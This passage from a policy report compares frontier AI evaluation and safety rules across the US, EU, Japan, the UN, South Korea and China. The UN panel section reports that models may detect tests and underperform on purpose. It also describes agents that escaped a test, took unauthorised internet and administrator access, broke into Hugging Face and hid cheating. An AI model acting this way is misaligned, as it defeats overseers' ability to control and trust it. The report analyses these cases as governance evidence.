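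The penalties would be "indirect". If a provider neglected its safety measures and its model helped criminals break into hospitals, the neglect alone would not lead to a penalty. The government would first ask for information and tell the provider what to fix, and the provider would risk punishment if it failed to respond. The outline is not quite clear about which failures would be penalized. One passage lists breaches of reporting duties and orders, while another also mentions ignoring recommendations.

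Foreign providers would be covered if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The group did not set a minimum number of users or a capability threshold. It had compared the European and American compute thresholds, but one member argued that the compute needed would keep falling and that Japan should also measure what models can do. A company that only builds another provider's already regulated model into its product would probably have lighter duties.

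The working group gave a practical reason for moving beyond advice: some companies did not cooperate when the government made inquiries under Article 16. The outline does not identify the companies or describe the inquiries, so it is hard to judge how serious the refusals were. They do show that some companies treated the law as voluntary.

Developers disagreed about what should replace it. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding incident reports and half-yearly risk reports for frontier developers. Google warned against a rigid approach, opposed pre-release duties, and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Google's limit would keep the number of reports small but exclude most near misses. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was more worried that rules would burden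 domestic companies if foreign providers could escape them.

### Voluntary reporting as a common base

Anthropic also proposed that a report under the Hiroshima Process should count towards a company's legal reporting duty in Japan. It wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report. This is probably the most practical argument for the Hiroshima Process. G7 governments already support the framework, 31 organisations have used version 2.0, and a company can answer the same questions wherever it is based. Binding rules with the same reach would need a treaty or many separate laws, and the US government opposes international AI rules.

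Once a company publishes an answer, employees may notice if it is untrue, and customers can hold the company to it. A false answer on the OECD's website might also break California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The objection that the framework verifies nothing is still mostly right. A company that answers honestly cannot report what its weak tests missed, and the same is true of the AI Office's requests for information. A company with something to hide can also choose not to take part. Japan's experience with its Article 16 inquiries makes this second problem hard to dismiss, even though they were separate from the Hiroshima Process.

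The framework therefore seems workable as a common way to describe how companies manage risk, but inadequate as evidence that a particular model is safe. If a company had already described its governance and testing process in a Hiroshima report, the Japanese government could accept that part and ask only for what was missing, such as details of an incident or results for a model finished after the report was published.

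However, giving the answers legal weight could make them less informative. A company writing for both the public and a regulator may leave out anything that a competitor could copy or a lawyer could use against it. The working group has promised to consider how to protect trade secrets. A confidential supplement would let companies be more candid with the government without making their public answers vaguer.

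## What do the UN and its scientific panel ask for?

The United Nations asks governments to agree on common ways of testing advanced AI, but it requires nothing of developers. Its scientific panel reviews evidence and has no mandate to prescribe policy. The requests come mainly from Secretary-General António Guterres, who in November 2026 urged member states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risk within a year. He spoke partly for the many countries that use frontier models but have no one who can test them.

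### What the panel can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the first co-chairs.

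The panel's job is to pull together existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Unlike CAISI and the AI Office, it has no mandate to test models. It also has no power to demand access to them, and its findings do not bind states or companies.

The resolution also excludes military matters from the panel's work. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore leaves out malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies. It does consider malicious use by terrorists and other private actors, but says the extent of that risk is still poorly understood.

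The principles in the preliminary report are about how the panel itself should work: independence, scientific credibility and rigour, a mix of disciplines, and inclusive participation. They are not rules for building or testing models, which would fit badly with the panel's non-prescriptive mandate. The panel presents what it says about evaluation and safeguards as findings. Other people spoke of "principles" at UN meetings in late 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the Security Council three principles, including that people must stay at the centre of decisions about AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the French-led Paris Call for AI Security.

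### The preliminary report on evaluation

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. One of its main complaints is that the companies being evaluated design most of the safety tests, while government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel argues that without standardised independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the public largely has to trust AI developers' goodwill.

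This was slightly overstated even in July, because CAISI was already running its own evaluations. But CAISI relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, and the AI Office could not compel them to hand over anything until August. The description is accurate for most other governments.

The panel also doubts the tests themselves. A model may have memorised the answers during training, which inflates its score. It may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which makes it look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators can't assume that these errors cancel out, because nobody knows how large either one is. The best models also score almost perfectly on many older tests, so the results no longer distinguish between them.

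The panel describes three responses, each with its own difficulty:

- **Changing tasks.** Evaluators can replace fixed questions with tasks that a model has to carry out in a simulated environment. These cost more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have invested enough in them.
- **Looking inside the model.** Researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge, for instance, whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check such a detector on a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than usual.
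- **Measuring after release.** Developers and authorities can track real use and collect incident reports. There is no common standard for doing this while protecting users' privacy, and developers cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

The panel says evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, surroundings and users. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window poses different risks from the same model with a web browser and permission to run code. If the panel is right, a single test of the model before release cannot cover every product companies later build on it. This finding is also relevant to the American state laws and the EU's systemic-risk duties, which mostly apply to the model.

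The panel notes that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The developers set those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. The panel also finds fault with how companies now practise human oversight, because putting a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It would rather assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement.

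The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also says, citing Stanford's AI Index, that some countries' AI laws contain "fundamentally contradictory rules", but gives no example of two rules that conflict. Its narrower finding, that jurisdictions have no comparable evaluation standards, is easier to support. The International Network's first guidance, published the same month, is not binding.

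The panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because good evidence about a danger may arrive too late to be useful if they wait for it. The panel does not tell them how to resolve this dilemma, but at the launch Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

### The September brief on loss of control

The panel's first thematic brief dealt with the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an incident the AI Office later asked about too. The agents gained unauthorised internet and administrator access, coordinated with each other and hid attempts to cheat, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

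The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a goal that departs from what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three were present in this case, in a real system rather than a laboratory.

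*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two interpretations of the incident. The first is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards in general are not keeping up with capabilities. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.

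The two readings are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better isolation of the test environment might have prevented the break-in, but that does not explain why the agents tried to get out. If agents can understand a safeguard and plan around it, stronger versions of today's safeguards may not hold for long. The incident is good evidence for the first reading. The second depends more on the wider research that the panel reviews, and one episode cannot show how common such behaviour is. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

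The harm came from a test, which is awkward for evaluation rules because an authority that asks for more dangerous-capability testing is also asking for capable models to run with few restrictions more often. The panel points to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warns that these may not be enough for more autonomous agents. It wants assurance to cover both the AI and the system around it, which for a safety test would include the computers the test runs on.

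### From Geneva to the Security Council

The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, which is a real gain in participation but not evidence of agreement. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already exists. The panel had similarly written in July that most of the necessary instruments exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

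On 23 September the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security, which France called while it held the presidency. Bengio, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the head of Hugging Face all spoke. The speakers had a good deal in common on evaluation:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported.
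- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier models.

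Two of the companies that would undergo these evaluations asked for common standards. They have a commercial reason to, since one set of tests costs less than several, but that doesn't make the request a bad one. Licensing is a much larger step, because an authority could then refuse permission.

The governments were further apart, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. The French foreign minister urged states to make rules together within the UN and to keep the development of AI in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control it. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Britain stressed company transparency and preparation for accidents, while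 China called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The United States and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so a binding Council rule on testing looks unlikely for now.

### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November in Bridgetown, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and the government of Barbados hosted together. He told reporters that protections against AI risks remained fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up". He called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would contain:

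- safety measures that countries hold in common;
- similar methods of testing;
- clear standards and safeguards;
- a minimum level of transparency;
- independent bodies to evaluate and oversee advanced models;
- help for countries that could not otherwise carry this out.

Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The American state laws mostly leave out near misses. In his speech to the summit, he also asked for comparable evaluations and common terms, but accepted that no single model of regulation would suit every country.

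The framework would not be binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He said countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He also cited existing support for action, including a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

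A non-binding framework could still help with testing if several countries wrote its definitions and reporting format into their own laws, because a developer could then prepare one set of evidence for all of them. Independent oversight is harder to achieve this way. An overseer needs access to models, and without legal authority it would have to ask developers for that access, much as CAISI does now.

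The deadline is ambitious. The International Network took about 20 months from its first meeting to complete its first guidance, though its members came from only nine countries and the EU, and most already ran technical institutes. The UN has 193 member states. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, so that each country would have at least a basic level of computing power. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and the call does not require anyone to evaluate a model.

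### Countries that have no evaluator

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the panel's preliminary report. Gill said the same about imported models and added that many governments are unprepared for incidents. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

Such a country could try to rely on other governments' tests, but much of what those governments learn stays private. CAISI has published only some of its evaluations, and developers send their full EU model reports to the AI Office. A health ministry in a small country would mostly have to use the developer's own public documents.

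Even with full access to the American results, the ministry might not find what it needs. Tests for hacking or weapons risk are little help in judging whether a model works safely in the local language. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may miss local kinds of misuse, such as a mobile money scam in East Africa. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

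The panel's second brief, published the day before the summit, says these countries do not need a frontier model to benefit from AI. They can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel says that data currently gets the least investment, although it has the highest reuse value. The panel also sees value in countries testing systems in their own languages. This is probably the most affordable kind of evaluation for a small state, because it depends more on fluent speakers and local experts than on a large computing cluster or a model with its safeguards off.

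The panel adds that countries can avoid many AI risks this way, but this applies only to risks from their own use of AI. Someone elsewhere can still use a frontier model to attack a country that uses only small, specialised systems. The panel says that frontier models need effective guardrails before and during deployment, and local-language testing does not provide them.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants legal leverage as well as technical capacity. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said this had to be a condition of sale. Such a switch could stop Barbadian hospitals or banks from using a faulty model that runs on the developer's servers, but it would not stop an attacker abroad or disable a model that somebody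 had already downloaded. Because Barbados is a small market, a developer could refuse its condition more easily than one set by the EU.

### Criticism of the panel

Governments argued about the panel's political balance before they created it. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Global North countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree, governments adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

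Oweke compares the panel with the UN's climate panel, where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. That gives them a stake in the findings, but each cycle takes six or seven years and approval has become a political fight. An AI report that took that long would be too outdated to be useful. Faster reports get less checking, especially thematic briefs, which Oweke says receive a lower level of scientific scrutiny. The September brief came out as an advance unedited version within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, so its broader conclusions deserve somewhat less weight.

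The other main criticism concerns money and employment. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The panel's preliminary report lists its own donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

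The UN's general position is that formal rules protect the panel's independence. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The secretariat, which Gill coordinates, provides administrative support but does not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules guard well against outside instructions, but less well against financial interests, which can affect a scientist's judgement without anyone giving an instruction. The severity of the September brief is some evidence that the panel is not protecting OpenAI, but a fuller public account of members' interests would address the concern better.

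The panel may also be biased towards the UN, which created it. It assumes that the UN is the leading global forum for risks of this scale, and its preliminary report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion may be sound, since the UN includes the countries that the G7 and the International Network leave out. But governments that already doubt the UN's role in AI, above all the United States, are unlikely to accept the suggestion as a purely scientific finding.

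## Where do the regimes overlap, and where do they conflict?

The regimes agree far more on what a developer should do than on which models the rules should cover. Most call for a written safety framework, tests for cyber and biological or chemical misuse, and reports of serious incidents. A developer can nearly always obey all of them at once. The closest thing to a conflict arose in June 2026, when the United States required a licence for any foreigner to use two Anthropic models. About seven weeks later, the EU gained the power to demand access to such models. Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem than conflicts, especially for models that companies use only in-house.

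The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | US federal | California, New York, Illinois | European Union | Japan and the G7 | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding law (New York and Illinois from January 2027) | Binding law, with a voluntary code of practice | Voluntary code; Japanese AI law without penalties | Advice to governments |
| Scope | Companies with CAISI agreements; models above a classified hacking threshold | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others that the Commission designates | Any developer of advanced AI that takes part | No developers |
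| Risks named | Cyber, biological and chemical (CAISI); hacking only (classified process) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Under the code: the same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves | Many, but not military use |
| Time of testing | Before and after release | Whenever the developer's own framework promises it | Before release and throughout the model's life | Throughout the model's life, including before release | None |
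| Tester | Government | Developer; outside evaluators optional | Developer and, under the code, normally outside evaluators; the AI Office may also test | Developer; the code recommends outside testers too | None |
| Safety documents to publish | None | Framework, and a report with each release | Under the code, summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | The code recommends a transparency report for each significant new release and disclosure of risk management policies; participants' answers also appear on the OECD's website | None |
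| Incident deadline | None | 15 days (California) or 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | None for declining a test | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

A comparison by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), which cites the laws section by section, gives the same thresholds and incident deadlines for the states and the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of nine sets of rules and proposals, differs on two points. It lists a 15-day incident deadline for Illinois, but the Illinois act allows 72 hours. It also gives January 2027 as the start date for SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Laws this similar are easy to confuse, but a company that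 relied on the 15-day figure could report an Illinois incident 12 days late.

The federal government has more power over developers than the federal column suggests. A company can decline a test without penalty, but in June the Commerce Department's use of export law led Anthropic to switch off two models. The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, as 高 reported for Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

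### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also have binding rules that can apply to some of the same developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects South Korean users. Article 32 requires companies responsible for the most compute-intensive AI to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as in the American states, and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely it could affect people. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry.

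South Korea's penalties are small. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. South Korea requires the risk assessment itself, which California does not, but California's maximum fine is about 50 times higher.

China's Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services through several sets of rules. According to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026), they mainly cover the legality of data, content labels and the protection of minors. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover safety assessment. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise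 people. Most public chatbots fall into this category.

China's regime, unlike those in the table, sets numerical pass marks. Companies use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which developed from a 2024 technical document. Under that document, testers draw questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

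These questions mostly concern content, such as subversion of the state, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could therefore pass and still be able to break into a hospital's network. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is only advice. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, where the leading American developers mostly don't operate, so in practice the Measures overlap with EU law mainly for Chinese companies that also sell in Europe.

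### What the rules have in common

CSIS compared six state bills, some of which never became law, with the safety chapter of the EU code, the companies' Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all also require developers to protect their models from theft.

CSIS attributes this agreement to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report that guided SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere. The agreement makes the rules easier to follow together, but it is weaker evidence that they work, because the lawmakers did not reach the same answer independently. CSIS describes the shared measures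 as a minimum that all sides could accept.

The framework is the easiest document to reuse. A developer must publish it in California and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The law firm Freshfields describes the EU's rules as more prescriptive than California's and more focused on filings to the regulator. One text could serve both purposes if it were detailed enough for the AI Office and the developer removed its secrets before publishing it.

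Test results are harder to reuse. CAISI, the NSA, the developer and an outside evaluator under the EU code could each test the same model's hacking ability, and no rule requires any of them to accept another's results. But EU law requires only the developer's own test. CAISI and the NSA can test only with the company's consent, and the outside evaluation comes from a voluntary code, though a company that has not signed the code must show that its own methods are adequate. Companies could therefore legally refuse much of the duplicated testing, even if they would find that difficult.

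The regimes also differ in what a third party evaluates. CSIS treats Illinois as having made third-party evaluation a firm duty, but the Illinois audit covers only procedure, as METR notes, while an evaluator under the EU code tests the model itself. A company that paid for both would be buying two different services.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) discusses the state clauses that accept equivalent federal standards. These clauses do not extend to foreign law, so a report to the EU AI Office cannot count as a report to California.

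### A model of 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it worldwide. The model's training compute is five times the EU threshold but half the threshold in the American states.

| Regime | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, unless the company persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk |
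| California, New York, Illinois | No |
| South Korea's safety duties | No |
| US classified process | Only if the model passes the hacking threshold and the company takes part |
| CAISI | Only if the company agrees to a test |
| Hiroshima Process | Only if the company takes part |
| China | Yes, if the company offers it to the Chinese public as a service that could influence opinion |

The company would have to evaluate the model and justify its release to the AI Office, while California would not require a transparency report. If the company had also trained a larger model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would be a frontier developer under California law and would have to publish a framework. The smaller model would still not need a transparency report, because that requirement applies only to frontier models.

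In estimates cited by CSIS, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, about five-sixths of the models above the EU threshold were below the American one. The true share may be lower, because developers rarely publish their training compute and Epoch may have missed some models above 10²⁶. The three it counted came from xAI and OpenAI, but METR lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that the state laws govern.

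Legislators have tried to cover cheaper models and then backed down. An earlier version of New York's act included models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, but the final act left them out. CSIS thinks the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted the original provision. Governor Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a high compute threshold. The EU can at least designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

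The regimes also differ on how much harm a company must report. If a covered model gave a user disastrous medical advice and the user died, the EU code would require a report within 10 days. The American state laws would probably not require one, because the death did not come from loss of control and a single death is far below their threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that used the American definition everywhere would miss many incidents it had to report in Europe. The EU code also requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

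Where the regimes differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by running the broadest set of tests, using the lowest threshold and meeting the earliest deadline. They conflict only when no amount of extra work would let a company satisfy every regime.

### Secret results and public reports

Publication requirements could conflict with national security secrecy. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Executive Order 14409 allows agencies to share the results of the classified hacking benchmark with developers, but developers could not lawfully publish classified details.

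These two rules do not really conflict. California's report covers assessments the company makes under its own framework, and the company can redact details to protect national security. The company can publish the results of its own hacking tests without mentioning the government's.

A harder case would arise if the company's own test suggested a low risk and the secret one a high risk. The company would then know that its public report understated the risk, and California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Without breaking the law, it could still repeat its own tests more thoroughly, describe the risk in more cautious general terms or postpone the release, though each option would mean more work or delay.

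The EU receives fuller information, which leaves more room for conflict. Article 55 requires the provider's own evaluation, which doesn't have to include another government's findings. But Article 91 lets the Commission demand information it needs to judge compliance. If the Commission demanded the classified result, the developer would risk prosecution at home if it complied and a fine in Europe if it refused. There is no public sign that the Commission has made such a demand, and it would have little reason to if it could test the model itself.

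Chinese companies could face a more lasting version of this problem. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Whether the AI Office is such a body is debatable. If it is, a Chinese developer would need Beijing's permission to answer its requests for test records stored in China. The AI Office sent its first requests in August to companies in Asia as well as the West, so the question may already have come up.

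### Access for foreign evaluators

The strongest candidate for a true conflict is an American order that stops foreigners from using a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department acted after another company reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and reach their hacking abilities.

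Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the directive for Mythos 5. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it, so outsiders relied largely on Anthropic's description.

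Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Commission officials and most of the experts they might appoint are foreign persons under American law. While the directive was in force, Anthropic could not have given them access without a US licence, and the AI Act contains no general exception for companies whose home government forbids access. The two rules would have conflicted if the department had refused a licence, but the directive ended 33 days before the Commission could use its power.

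A similar clash could happen again, although the legal basis for the American order is disputed. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code but not the model as a whole. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although industry relies on three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 to argue that it isn't one. A bill in Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. If a court agrees, a future government would find it harder to repeat the order.

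The other access disputes of 2026 did not involve conflicting legal duties. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a voluntary arrangement, not a formal demand under the AI Act. Anthropic agreed in June to provide the model, but on 1 July the Commission said that this had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had waited about five months from Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos, compared with about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The export directive lasted only 18 days, so it explains at most part of the wait.

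The British case was similar. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. Neither the request nor British testing had legal force, so there was no legal conflict, but the request kept Britain's evaluators from looking for problems in Mythos 5.1 before its release.

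The EU code's requirements for outside evaluation are easier to reconcile with American secrecy. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, and they may need a version of the model with few safeguards or a view of its internal activity. METR notes that such deep access has to be compatible with the model's security. A developer that could not admit foreign evaluators could hire American ones, which would leave it fewer to choose from but satisfy both governments.

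### Different limits on acceptable risk

Regimes can differ on whether a model is safe enough without creating a legal conflict, because none of them requires a company to release anything. If the EU's process shows that a model needs stronger safeguards and the US government has no objection to the model, the company can lawfully add the safeguards or wait. It can also lawfully wait if only the US government is concerned. The strictest regime therefore determines the release date, at least for a company that wants to launch everywhere at once.

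Regimes would conflict if one authority ordered a model's release or continued operation while another forbade it. No current safety regimes conflict in this way, and California has no substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). That could change, as on 18 September Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, "kill switches" and broader incident reporting. Of these, a power to shut down models would be the most likely to cause a conflict, for instance if a federal agency depended on a model that California wanted to switch off.

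A company could also create a conflict for itself by publishing one set of risk limits in California and giving the EU's AI Office a stricter one. California could then hold it to the published limits while the AI Office judged it by the stricter ones, and the difference might make one of the documents misleading. The company can avoid this by writing a single framework with the stricter limits.

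A company can comply with both Chinese and Western rules by filtering answers by country or offering a separate version of its model, even though China's content rules require a model to avoid political answers that European users may expect. This costs money and makes a safety test of one version less informative about the other.

### Models that never leave the company

The biggest gap concerns the internal use of models before release. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spent six months using it for its own AI research, most regimes would require nothing of the company during that time. CAISI and the NSA could test the model only with the company's agreement. China's Interim Measures do not cover services that the public cannot use.

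The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and METR notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. However, one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggests that a model used internally can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others. A company whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its commercial products might therefore fall under the Act, while a company that uses such a model only for research probably would not.

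California is usually the more lenient of the two, but it is stricter here because its duties on frameworks and risk summaries also cover internal use. These duties give an authority some information before release, but they do not guarantee that anyone has tested the model.

### Open weights outside a regulator's reach

The EU's systemic-risk duties also apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, including those that foreign companies put on the European market. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe, and a recall cannot remove copies from people's computers. The American state laws add a revenue condition, which a small foreign laboratory might not meet.

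The US federal process helps even less. According to 高, two people at a White House meeting in August said that officials had told companies the framework would not cover open-weight models for now. This may be because early access for defenders makes more sense when a company can control who uses a model afterwards. Even so, the government's main hacking test leaves out models whose users can remove the safeguards.

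Any institute can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, as Japan's did with GLM-5.2. The problem is what to do about a bad result once the model is public. The rules also do little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Under EU guidelines, people who modify a model normally become the provider of a new one if they use one-third of the original training compute, but removing safeguards can take far less. People who remove safeguards this way have no duty to evaluate the altered model, though they may break other laws if they use it for crime.

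### Agents that other companies build

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Most frontier rules apply to the model's developer, and CSIS notes that California and New York impose duties only on that developer. If a start-up connected a tested model to a customer's bank account and email, it would not have to run a frontier safety evaluation of the combination. The EU's high-risk rules could apply to an agent for a listed use, such as credit scoring, but most of those rules don't start until December 2027.

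The EU code partly covers agents after release. According to METR's summary, signatories must tell downstream businesses and users how to report incidents to the signatory. These reports could alert a developer to agent behaviour that its own tests missed, but only if those businesses and users recognise the problem and report it.

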